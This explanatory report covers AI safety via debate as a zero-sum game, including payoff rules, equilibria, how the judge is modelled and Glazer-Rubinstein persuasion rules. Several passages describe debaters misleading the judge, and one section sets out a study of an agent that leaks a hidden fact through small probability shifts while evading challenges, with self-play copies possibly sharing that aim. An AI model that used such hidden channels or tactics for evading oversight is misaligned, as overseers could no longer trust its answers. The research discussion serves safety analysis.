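# Debate as a zero-sum game: how turn order, number of turns and statement limits shape optimal play

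## The debate game and what its designer can choose

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI agents answer the same question and then take turns arguing before a judge, usually a human, who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most later theory starts from their game or a variant of it.

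Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. Developers often train a system on human approval. For example, people watch a simulated robot attempt a backflip and pick the better attempts, and the system learns to produce more like them. These people don't need to be able to do a backflip, but they do have to recognise a good one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point to the Go program AlphaGo, some of whose moves looked wrong to human experts. Training on human approval of each move would have taught the system to avoid those moves. It is worse when people approve a plan because its flaw is too subtle for them to see, since the system then learns to write plans with subtle flaws.

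One remedy is to have a second system point out the flaw. But the second system may allege a flaw that isn't there, so the first needs a chance to reply. That reply may also be flawed, and so on. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this regress. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, compares the agents to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

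AI researchers also use "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and then vote on the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two uses, and this report covers only debate before a judge.

### The game step by step

In its simplest version the game of Irving and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
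3. The agents take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

The game is zero-sum because exactly one agent wins, so anything that raises one agent's probability of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Other versions give the agents graded scores that sum to zero. The judge needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each statement is about a sentence long.

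Each agent chooses its own answer. An agent that thinks its opponent has the right answer can give the same one and compete on how well it supports it, whereas in a courtroom or a school debate someone has to defend the weaker case. The agents learn by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. This also keeps the two sides about equally strong.

After training, a user needs only the first two steps, because the argument's purpose was to produce a training signal. An agent that has lost many debates over bad answers learns to open with answers that would survive an attack, so the user can accept such an answer without watching the attack. Similarly, a Go program that learned by playing games to the end can recommend a single move. Skipping the argument saves a lot of human time, but the user then relies entirely on the training. If the agent has learned answers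 that win by trickery, the user gets those answers with no opponent there to object. Irving and colleagues mention that the agents could still simulate debates at this stage to strengthen their answers.

### Solving the vacation question

In one example, two agents debate the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice goes first and answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

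Here, Bali looks obviously right to the judge until the passport comes up, then Alaska does, then Bali again. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when an agent resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

One can work out what good players would do by backward induction, which marks the winner at every possible ending and then works back towards the first move, assuming that each speaker picks the statement that is best for them. The agent about to speak wins from a given position if at least one available statement leads to a win for them, and loses otherwise.

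The original example leaves most of the tree open, so some of it has to be filled in. Suppose Alice names a place first, Bob must name a different one, and then each makes one statement, Alice before Bob. Suppose also that the judge prefers Bali unless an objection to it stands unanswered, that the passport is the only objection anyone can raise, and that an agent who abandons its own answer loses. The endings then look like this, with Bob already choosing his best reply:

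| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | Alice's statement | Bob's best reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Bali | The passport won't arrive in time | Expedited service takes two weeks | Bob |
| Alaska | Bali | Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer | Bali has nicer beaches | Bob |
| Alaska | Bali | Wait, no, Hawaii | Bali still beats Alaska | Bob |
| Bali | Alaska | Bali has nicer beaches | The passport won't arrive in time | Bob |
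| Bali | Alaska | Expedited passport service takes two weeks | Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer | Alice |

In the first row, Bob could also have praised the beaches, but he doesn't because that would leave the passport objection standing and lose him the debate. One step earlier, Alice chooses her statement. If she opened with Alaska, she loses whatever she says. If she opened with Bali, one statement wins, and she can choose it. She therefore opens with Bali, which is the answer the user gets.

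Perfect players never have the exchange over the passport objection, because Alice can see how it would end and so avoids Alaska. With ten possible statements at each of four turns, there are 10,000 possible debates, and the judge reads only one of them, four statements long. That one line of argument can stand in for the whole tree because each speaker was free to leave it at any turn and would have done so if leaving had helped. This inference needs strong players. If Alice overlooks a winning objection, the judge learns little from her defeat about the branches nobody explored. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that nothing guarantees that training arrives at optimal play.

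It also needs suitable rules. If Bali has a second apparent drawback, such as a rumoured hotel strike that has in fact ended, Alice can answer only one of the two objections in advance. Bob then uses the last word to raise the other, and Alaska wins. Alice loses because the rules allow her one statement when she needs two, not because Bali is a worse destination or the judge is less capable.

### Strategies, values and equilibria

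A strategy specifies what an agent would say in every position that could come up, including those that never do. A pure strategy fixes one move for each position, while a mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random, with chosen probabilities. In the vacation game, each speaker hears everything said before, so there is no need to randomise. Randomising can help if the agents speak at the same time. Suppose Alice must decide which of the two objections to Bali to raise while Bob decides which one to answer. Alice wins if Bob answers the wrong objection, and Bob wins otherwise, so either can be beaten if they are predictable. The best either can do is toss a coin, and then each wins half the time.

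That half is the value of the game, the expected payoff each side can guarantee under best play by both. Formally, it is the most Alice can secure when Bob then does his worst:

value = max over Alice's strategies of (min over Bob's strategies of Alice's expected payoff)

In a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies, swapping the max and the min gives the same number.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by deviating alone. Kovařík and Carey use a standard theorem that all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoff. The answers can still differ between equilibria. For example, Alice could be given an extra statement at the end of the vacation game with two drawbacks. If she names Bali, she can answer whichever objection Bob raises. If she names Alaska, Bob can answer one objection to Bali and she ends with the other.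 She wins either way, so there is an equilibrium in which she tells the user the truth and another in which she doesn't, and she has no incentive to prefer the truthful one.

Two other notions differ from Nash equilibrium in what an agent must know about its opponent. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does, so an agent that has one can ignore the opponent's plans. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first to the strategy that gives it the best outcome given how the other player, the follower, will respond. The follower sees that strategy and plays a best response.

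This difference affects the strength of the guarantee a proof about debate provides. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) prove a Stackelberg guarantee that for every strategy Alice might commit to, including dishonest ones, Bob has a strategy that limits her payoff. Bob's strategy may change with Alice's, since the proof constructs his from hers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for each player, and calls the Stackelberg condition technically much weaker. The condition is weaker because it leaves Bob to find out which strategy Alice is using, while a dominant strategy works against all of them.

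### What is given and what the designer picks

Economists call it mechanism design when someone starts from the outcome they want and works back to the rules that would make self-interested players produce it. Kovařík and Carey treat debate in this way. They separate the debate environment, which the designer generally has to accept, from the design elements, which the designer sets. For the question of where to eat tonight, the two lists might look like this:

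| Element | Who settles it | In the restaurant debate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds and their probabilities | Given | All the ways the restaurants and your tastes might be |
| Questions and answers that exist at all | Given | Anything one could ask or reply about dinner |
| Distance of an answer from the truth | Given | How dissatisfied you would be at that restaurant |
| Checks the judge is able to make | Given | Comparing two menus |
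| The question put and the answers allowed | Designer | "Which of these five?" |
| Language | Designer | Full sentences, or only yes and no |
| Protocol: what an agent may say next | Designer | No repeating a point |
| Stopping rule | Designer | Stop after six statements |
| Which check the judge makes at the end | Designer | The two menus in dispute |
| Incentives | Designer | 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser |

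A program can enforce some of these rules, such as a ban on repeating a sentence word for word or a limit on the number of rounds. Others need a judge to notice when an agent is rephrasing an old point, or when neither agent has anything relevant left to say.

In the formal game, chance draws a world, and both debaters see it. They choose answers simultaneously, then take turns arguing until the stopping rule applies, and the judge makes one check. Each debater then receives a payoff between −1 and 1, and the two payoffs sum to zero. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, with ties broken at random. The debate error is the distance between that outcome and the truth. Assuming that debaters see the whole world is a simplification, and Kovařík and Carey note that the model extends to debaters who see only part of it. That extension matters for a question about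 your own preferences, which the debaters can only guess at.

The game can be split into two easier ones, choosing answers and then arguing for them. Once the answers are fixed, each side hears everything said in the argument, so backward induction gives the argument a value. Write v(a₁, a₂) for its value to debater 1 when the answers are a₁ and a₂. If both debaters expect to argue optimally, they can replace the argument with this number. They then choose answers by playing a game on a table of these values, in which one debater picks the row and the other picks the column. If the designer randomises who argues first and otherwise treats both debaters equally, then v(a₂, a₁) = −v(a₁, a₂), and neither debater has an advantage before the game starts.

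The designer wants the debate error to be small under best play. Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth-promoting if, in every world that could occur and in every Nash equilibrium, the outcome lies within ε of the truth. If ε is zero, they call it truth-promoting. They also define a weaker condition, truth promotion in expectation, which averages the error over worlds and over the equilibrium's randomness. A debate can meet this condition despite large errors in some worlds, if those worlds are rare enough.

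Requiring every equilibrium to pass the test is strict. The vacation game with two drawbacks and the last word for Alice fails because one of its equilibria ends in Bali but another ends in Alaska. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) is more lenient and imagines an "epistemic planner" who steers the debaters to whichever equilibrium is best for the truth, which the paper describes as an idealisation. Training has no such planner, so the strict requirement seems right for self-play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep it, requiring every equilibrium to give correct answers on almost all questions drawn from some distribution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds an efficiency requirement that honesty also be the best response for debaters with realistic computing limits, so that training has a chance of reaching an honest equilibrium.

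Kovařík and Carey count incentives among the things the designer sets, which assumes that the agents want what the rules reward. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, drop this assumption. Their designer commits to a reward schedule without knowing the agents' preferences or abilities, and each agent maximises the reward plus some utility of its own. A debater with a private stake in the answer might accept losing the debate to get the answer it prefers, and the game is then no longer zero-sum in what the players care about. Most research on debate keeps the simpler assumption, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) still describes the zero-sum game of winning the argument as a standard approach.

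### Why the judge is part of the rules

Kovařík and Carey deliberately leave the judge, who decides the winner, out of the set of players. They suggest viewing the judge as a parameter. Changing the judge changes the payoffs, the checks, which answers are legal and when the debate ends, but not the possible worlds or the language. If the judge asks questions during the debate, Kovařík and Carey would add a "chance" player who follows a fixed strategy.

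The mathematics of two-player zero-sum games applies as long as the judge is not a player with goals and strategies of their own. With the judge as a third player, the game need not have a single value, and the outcome would depend on what the judge believes about the debaters' plans. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyzes a model in which the judge chooses a best strategy against those of two competing debaters. Messages don't directly affect the debaters' payoffs in this model, and under best play the judge's expected error is the same after the debate as without it. Debate cannot increase this error because the judge can always ignore the transcript. But the debaters can settle on messages that carry no information, which makes ignoring them sensible. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

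That result depends on statements carrying no penalty and being uncheckable. Kovařík and Carey's judge can run a check, and their analysis of simple debates excludes false statements because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could test and penalise it. Irving and colleagues also had a practical reason to hold the judge fixed. In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, they trained the judge beforehand and then kept it unchanged, because training it jointly with the debaters would have required knowing the truth during the game, which debate is meant to make unnecessary.

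Treating the judge as a rule has a drawback when the judge is human, because nobody has written that rule down. The designer can choose, instruct or train judges, but cannot set their verdicts directly.

### The central claim

Whether honest answers win therefore depends on how actual judges respond to arguments. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, they hope that in all Nash equilibria both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play can approximately find such equilibria, and that the resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained without safety measures.

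The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is somewhat plausible. An agent attacking a false answer needs to find only one flaw, and under the intended rules exposing it is enough, even if the liar made several other points. But the judge has to accept the refutation. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that the judge doesn't accept, even though both agents do.

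In a model from *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), small changes to a debate can reverse its outcome. Agents commit to one of two answers in turn and then present evidence, and each mainly wants the human to choose the answer it gave. Every piece of evidence for the true answer moves the human slightly more, or slightly less, than a piece for the false one, and the debate is long enough for that difference to outweigh the human's prior opinion. With two agents, both give whichever answer is slightly easier to support, even if each would slightly prefer the human to choose the other. With three agents, or any larger odd number, they instead give the answer they would slightly prefer the human to choose, because one answer always has more agents behind it and the small difference in evidence has no tie to break. Adding a third agent can therefore turn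 a right answer into a wrong one, so competition alone does not secure the truth in this model. The model is a toy, however, and its human takes no account of the fact that the agents select their evidence.

Testing the claim depends on what counts as a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* objects that earlier experiments used questions with known answers and treated defending an incorrect answer as lying. In the ordinary sense, a lie also requires that the speaker believe the statement is false. A debater that believes a wrong answer can defend it without lying, and an opponent with the same mistaken belief has no reason to object.

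## What the winner is paid for

### Why one side has to lose

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but rejected the idea because the designer has no test for honesty. The judge can only reward statements that sound honest, and two agents that are rewarded together can agree on a consistent but false story. The proposal was appealing because a debate that both sides can win sounds healthier than a zero-sum one, and training agents to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training them to deceive.

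Suppose both agents have given the same wrong answer, and either could show why it is wrong. If the judge gives each agent a reward of 1 for seeming honest, an agent that exposes the error can't get more than the 1 it already has, and may get less if the judge doesn't follow the explanation. If the winner instead gets 1, the loser gets −1 and both get 0 for a tie, exposing the error raises an agent's reward from 0 to 1.

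Kovařík has argued that even mild departures from zero-sum payoffs can stop an agent from pointing out a flaw in its opponent's proposal. Abram Demski quotes the argument in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, which reaches the opposite conclusion. In the argument's example, an agent notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the agent's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If the chances were even before, and the 5 points apply only to debates the judge decides, the agent wins 49.5% of the time, loses 40.5% and confuses the judge in the remaining 10%. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the agent's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.09 if confusion means a draw. If confusion means that both lose, it falls to −0.01, so the agent does better to keep quiet.

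### Interested parties who can't lie

Economists studied opposed advisers long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between parties with a stake in a decision brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the information is verifiable, so the parties can withhold facts but not invent them.

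A suspicious decision-maker may not need competition to learn the truth. If goods carry a certified grade from 1 to 10, a seller with a 10 shows the certificate, so silence means 9 at most. A seller with a 9 then shows it too, and so on down the scale. This "unravelling" requires a buyer who knows that the certificate exists and what the seller wants. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition generally can't replace that knowledge. But it can reduce or remove the need for it if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the key condition, which is that in every state of the world some party wants that state known. Full disclosure is then the only equilibrium.

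Zero-sum debate relies on the same logic. Any fact that moves the judge towards one answer helps the agent defending it, so that agent has a reason to bring it up. Rivalry alone doesn't guarantee such a reason, as an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica shows. Two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of consumers, and each can reveal only whether its own drug works for a given consumer. Half of the consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better one only if they think it more likely than not to work. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of consumers, and if both reveal, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing.

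These companies compete, but their sales don't add up to a fixed total, and neither can say anything about the other's drug. If each could also reveal whether the rival's drug works, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. So it matters that a debater can attack its opponent's answer as well as praise its own. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out useful information with useless messages, which is a strong assumption when the judge is human.

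*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what the two parties submit but not how much they know. Because a party may stay silent out of ignorance, unravelling no longer works, and the arbitrator has to adjust the decision rule to how well informed each party is likely to be.

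For example, suppose that a fact is equally likely to favour either side. The plaintiff knows it with probability 0.9 and the defendant with probability 0.5, independently, and whoever benefits from the fact submits it if they know it. If neither submits anything, the fact favours the defendant with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The burden of proof falls on the plaintiff because a plaintiff with a good case could probably have proved it. Silence is easier to interpret in self-play, because two copies of one model have roughly the same information, so their joint silence favours neither side. Still, the designer has to choose a rule for how the judge interprets silence.

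### Assigned sides and free choice

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, a debater can choose which side to argue, unlike Shin's plaintiff, who can't argue for the defendant. Irving and colleagues leave the choice open because the designer doesn't know beforehand what would count as fooling the judge, and because rewarding one agent for doing so would explicitly train it to deceive. They assign sides only in experiments, where one agent is honest and the other lies. If the honest agent beats any liar, an agent free to choose would do best to be honest. Assigning sides also makes sense for human debaters, who might otherwise both tell the truth simply because they are inclined to.

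A judge's mistakes affect the two set-ups very differently. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, the right answer wins 60% of the debates between them, and agents who give the same answer tie. With a payoff of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, the right answer averages 0.2 against the wrong one and 0 against itself, while the wrong answer averages −0.2 against the right one and 0 against itself. The right answer is therefore better whatever the opponent does, so both agents give it and the user always gets it. With assigned sides, the same judge picks the wrong answer in 40% of debates.

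Free choice magnifies a bias in the judge just as much. If the right answer wins only 45% of debates, both agents give the wrong answer, and the user never gets the right one. With assigned sides, the right answer would still win 45% of the time.

All this requires that agents be allowed to agree, and that agreeing be better for them than losing. Demski at first assumed that debaters would avoid giving the same answer because neither could win if they did, so one of them would always have to lie. In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he expected both agents to be honest when they answer simultaneously. Demski agreed that a debater prefers a draw to a loss, but still doubted that the worse answer reliably loses. Forcing the second speaker to give a different answer would also create a problem if researchers found a way to detect lying inside a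 neural network. They couldn't penalise lying without punishing the second agent for doing the only thing the rules left it able to do.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish any agent that its opponent shows to be misleading. This would apply whatever the agents answer, even if the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered.

### Win-or-lose verdicts and graded scores

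A Go player who is behind often starts a large fight. This lowers the expected final score but raises the chance of winning, which is all that matters because a narrow loss counts the same as a heavy one. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to take the same kind of risk if the judge only names a winner.

Suppose Bob is slightly behind near the end of a debate, and the judge privately scores him on a scale from −1 to 1. If he keeps arguing honestly, he will finish at −0.2. He could instead make a misleading claim that Alice will probably expose.

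| Bob's move | Judge's final score for Bob | Average payoff if only winning counts | Average payoff if Bob receives the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue on honestly | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Make the misleading claim | 0.2 with probability 0.3, −0.8 with probability 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

If Bob is rewarded only for winning, he misleads the judge, because honesty is certain to lose and the misleading claim wins 30% of the time. If he receives the score itself and Alice receives its negative, he does better to be honest. The graded score discourages only risks that lower his average score. That seems about right, because a losing debater may also gamble by searching for a subtle argument that could be correct and important.

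Graded scores require more from the judge, and it isn't clear how to ask people for them, according to Irving and colleagues. They note that win-or-lose verdicts can replace a smooth score if the verdicts are noisy enough. A judge who scores Bob at −0.2 might vote for him 40% of the time, and one who scores him at −0.8 might vote for him 10% of the time. The average payoffs in the table's last two columns would then be the same. So the incentive to gamble comes from the sharp cut-off, where a slightly better score earns a complete victory.

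Kovařík and Carey use a graded payoff that depends on the answers themselves. In their model, called feature debate, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters argue by revealing features of the world. The judge starts with correct probabilities, updates them properly on what the debaters reveal and ends with a best estimate b. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, debater 1 receives

u₁ = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

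and debater 2 receives the negative of this. In words, a debater earns its opponent's distance from the judge's final belief minus its own.

For example, suppose the question is how much you would enjoy a certain restaurant, and the true answer is 0.7. Debater 1 answers 0.7 and debater 2 answers 0.9, so debater 1 wants the judge's belief to be low and debater 2 wants it to be high. Suppose also that under optimal play the belief ends at 0.6 if debater 2 speaks first and at 0.8 if debater 1 does. Debater 1 receives the distance between debater 2's answer and the final belief, minus the distance for its own answer. That is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 in the second. The order is random, so debater 1 gains 0.1 on average, and debater 2 loses the same amount by exaggerating.

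If debater 2 had answered 0.75, debater 1 would have received 0.05 in one case and −0.05 in the other, which average to 0. Kovařík and Carey prove that this holds in general. The optimal answers are exactly those between the two beliefs, so here any answer from 0.6 to 0.8 is optimal, and an optimal answer can be off by up to 0.1.

The formula does not include the truth, so a debater under this rule forecasts the judge's final belief. That forecast is accurate about the world only if the judge's belief is. For example, if the features that the debaters have time to reveal could only bring the judge's belief to between 0.3 and 0.4, the optimal answers would also be in that range, even though you would enjoy the restaurant at 0.7.

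### Paying for every turn

If the payoff comes only at the end, an agent that lies early has a reason to keep defending the lie. Irving and colleagues consider replacing the agents at every step. A new Alice and a new Bob each make one statement, and the judge decides which of them won. A later Alice then has no reason to defend an earlier Alice's lie or honest mistake.

However, the judge's task becomes harder. An amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing, even afterwards, which moves were mistakes. Games with many players are also harder to solve, and the most impressive results in training game-playing systems had come from two-player zero-sum self-play. But the version with many agents may be more powerful, because it can reproduce any two-agent debate by giving every Alice the same score, whereas Irving and colleagues know of no natural way to do the reverse.

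Demski keeps the same two agents throughout but scores each turn. After every statement, the judge decides whether it defeats the previous one, assuming for now that no later statement will defeat it. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A speaker who concedes or fails to convince the judge gets nothing. The points add up over the debate, which has some chance of ending after each turn.

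In Demski's example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first agent suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead, which convinces the judge. The first agent replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This convinces the judge again, and the second agent concedes. Each agent has gained 1 and lost 2, so both finish at −1.

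The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate might end straight after a lie. Suppose the debate ends after each turn with probability p, and the opponent refutes every lie whenever the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, a lie that convinces the judge earns 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, so lying always gains a little. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half, so an agent with nothing honest left to say prefers to concede.

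The same penalty discourages honest objections. Suppose the first agent lies and the second can expose the lie, but the first would then have a 60% chance of finding a false but convincing reply. Ignoring the chance that the debate ends early, objecting earns an average of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so the second agent concedes and the lie stands. If only the final verdict counted, the second agent would object, since a 40% chance of winning is better than a certain loss. Shah raised this problem, and Demski granted that an opponent's chance of finding a convincing false reply would have to stay below 50% in all cases, "a pretty high bar". Demski later added a note to the essay acknowledging that it gives little argument for preferring payoffs that aren't zero-sum.

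Shah and Demski disagreed mainly about whether there is always a convincing false reply to an honest argument. If there is, Shah argued, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski accepted this for sufficiently clever players but hoped that honest replies would at least be easier to find during training. Scoring every turn might make them easier to find, since an agent could learn from the judge's reactions to its own statement and to the opponent's next one, without planning many moves ahead.

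### Rewarding ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the agents, or would take too long to debate. An agent that can never win by admitting this will make something up, but if admitting it always wins, no agent will ever answer anything. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to reward an agent for admitting ignorance only if it also argues successfully that the ignorance is justified.

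In the vacation debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to weigh. Let s be the probability that he can do this. If Alice wins whenever he fails, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1, her average score is 1 − 2s. She loses almost every time on an easy question, where s is close to 1, and wins almost every time on a question that nobody can settle. The game stays zero-sum, and the opponent can attack a claim of ignorance like any other answer. An agent can make a similar case by showing that a question would take more turns to settle than the debate allows.

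If the debate is a draw when the judge says "I don't know", a losing agent has a reason to confuse the judge, because a draw scores 0 and a loss scores −1. Shah suggested a rule of this kind, in which nobody gets a reward or the agents split it, and Kovařík and Carey likewise mention judges who may ignore suspicious or uninformative debates. Making both agents lose would remove the reason to confuse the judge, but it would bring back the problem Kovařík raised, of the flaw that is hard to explain. Asking an agent to defend its ignorance avoids having to choose between these rules, because that agent is then responsible for the claim.

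Judges still have to set the standard of proof, and if they are too sceptical, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Designers would notice this, because the agents would claim ignorance all the time. They might not notice the opposite error, in which judges aren't sceptical enough and an agent can't win by pointing out that its opponent should have admitted ignorance.

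### Debaters who want more than to win

Agents may also want things that the designer doesn't reward, as Bergemann and colleagues allow. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) studies an agent that also wants to influence what the judge learns along the way. In the paper's example, an agent has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. It also wants the judge to suspect that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks evidence that hints at this. The judge reaches the correct verdict but comes away with a suspicion that nobody has debated.

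Their agent maximises Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures success at the official task, Ψ measures success at the hidden one, and λ is the weight the agent gives to the hidden task. Holland and colleagues study strategies that pursue the hidden task while keeping average Φ above an acceptable level. Here, Φ is the probability of winning and Ψ is the information, in bits, that the judge's view of the debate reveals about a hidden yes-or-no fact.

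They apply this to a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024. Alice claims that a long computation, which may consult human judgment, outputs "yes" with probability at least two thirds. At each of T steps she states the probability that the next bit is 1, and the protocol draws the bit with that probability, using a random number that neither agent controls. Bob can stop the debate and challenge her latest probability. The judge then samples that one step and decides who is right. If Bob never challenges a probability, the judge accepts the last bit as the answer.

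Alice's trick is to raise every probability by a small amount Δ if the hidden fact is true and lower it by Δ if it is false. The protocol's precision parameter, d, is at least 150 and is larger when errors in single steps can affect the final result more. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.5 percentage points of the computation's true probability of outputting "yes". Above that limit, larger shifts increase her risk of a successful challenge.

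The information that leaks grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to know about the hidden fact. Δ is squared for the same reason that halving a coin's slight bias quadruples the number of tosses needed to notice it. This result assumes that no step is nearly certain either way and that the judge starts out unsure about the hidden fact.

In the proof, a debate has to be very long to reveal much, because the message is hidden in tiny numerical errors. With d at its minimum of 150, the shift has to stay below 1/2,400, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. But a debater arguing in ordinary language, like the one in the bridge example, can choose among many true statements and might convey a hint in a single sentence. The theorem doesn't cover that case, which seems more worrying in practice.

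As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as the latest one. An honest Alice then still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while an Alice who shifts every number by 1/(d√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. The window catches shifts that would otherwise have been safe for her only if it is longer than 256 steps, and checking it takes the judge extra work. It also catches only errors that are biased in one direction. Alice could presumably raise some numbers and lower others in a pattern that averages out to zero and still reveals the hidden fact. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

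They also consider rewarding agents for staying close to the probabilities that human judgment would give, but an agent that values its hidden aim enough will accept the lower reward. Self-play could make this worse, because the theorems assume an honest Bob, and a Bob trained as a copy of Alice may share her hidden aim. He would still gain by exposing any distortion he could prove, unless the hidden aim mattered more to him than winning. But he has no reason to object to a true but slanted statement, because the judge wouldn't reward him for it.

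## An exact solution for debates limited to two arguments

Besides setting the payoffs, the designer has to decide who speaks when and how the judge should turn what the debaters say into a verdict. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, solved this problem for an example small enough to check by hand.

Five facts bear on a question. Each favours either Alice's side or Bob's, independently and with equal probability, so there are 32 possible states of the world. The right answer is the side that at least three facts favour. Alice and Bob know all five facts, and the judge knows none. Each debater wants to win regardless of the facts, so the game is zero-sum. A debater makes an argument by proving that one fact favours their own side. Debaters can't lie or present facts that favour the opponent.

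Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two arguments in the whole debate, to represent the judge's limited time and attention. They chose this limit because a judge with time for three arguments could ask Alice for three facts and let her win if she produced them, which would always give the right answer. Either Alice makes both arguments, or each debater makes one at the same time, or Alice makes one and Bob answers with one. The designer then chooses a persuasion rule, which states who wins after each combination of arguments. A debater who has no argument to make loses.

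The designer wants to minimise mistakes, which are states in which the wrong side wins under best play. A state in which each side wins half the time counts as half a mistake. {1,2} denotes the state in which facts 1 and 2 favour Alice and the other three favour Bob.

### One debater speaks twice

Suppose only Alice speaks. If any two facts are enough for her to win, she wins wrongly in all ten states where she has exactly two. The judge can do better by requiring two neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3. Alice then wins wrongly in {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,5}, and loses wrongly in {1,3,5}, for a total of five mistakes.

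The best rule splits the facts into two groups, {1,2,3} and {4,5}, and requires Alice to present two facts from the same group. If she has three or more facts, two of them must be in the same group, so she always wins when she should. She wins wrongly only when her facts are {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} or {4,5}, for a total of four mistakes.

The minimum is four mistakes. The rule can be treated as a list of winning pairs of facts. Each pair causes one mistake, in the state where Alice has those two facts and no others. It also lets her win in three of the ten states where she has exactly three facts, and any of those ten states that no pair covers is another mistake. Two pairs leave at least four of the ten uncovered, for a total of at least six mistakes. Three pairs leave at least one uncovered, for a total of at least four. With four or more pairs, the pairs alone cause at least four mistakes.

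Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) proved in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* that the judge can't improve on this by tossing a coin after some pairs. If a rule uses coin tosses, let p be the lowest probability of winning, other than 0, that it gives Alice after any pair. If she deserves to win in at least half of the states where p is her best chance, raising p to the next higher probability in the rule, or to 1 if there is none, can't add mistakes. Otherwise, lowering p to 0 can't add mistakes. Repeating this step removes every coin toss.

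### Both speak at once

Now suppose each debater makes one argument without hearing the other's. Glazer and Rubinstein place the facts in a circle, so that 5 is next to 1, and let Bob win if his fact is next to Alice's. If Alice has three facts in a row, she argues the middle one and wins. If she has only two facts and they aren't neighbours, Bob argues the fact between them and wins. If they are neighbours, say 1 and 2, Bob has to guess whether to argue 5 or 3. If she has three facts that aren't in a row, he also has to guess. These last two cases cover five states each, and each side wins half the time in all ten, so the rule makes five mistakes.

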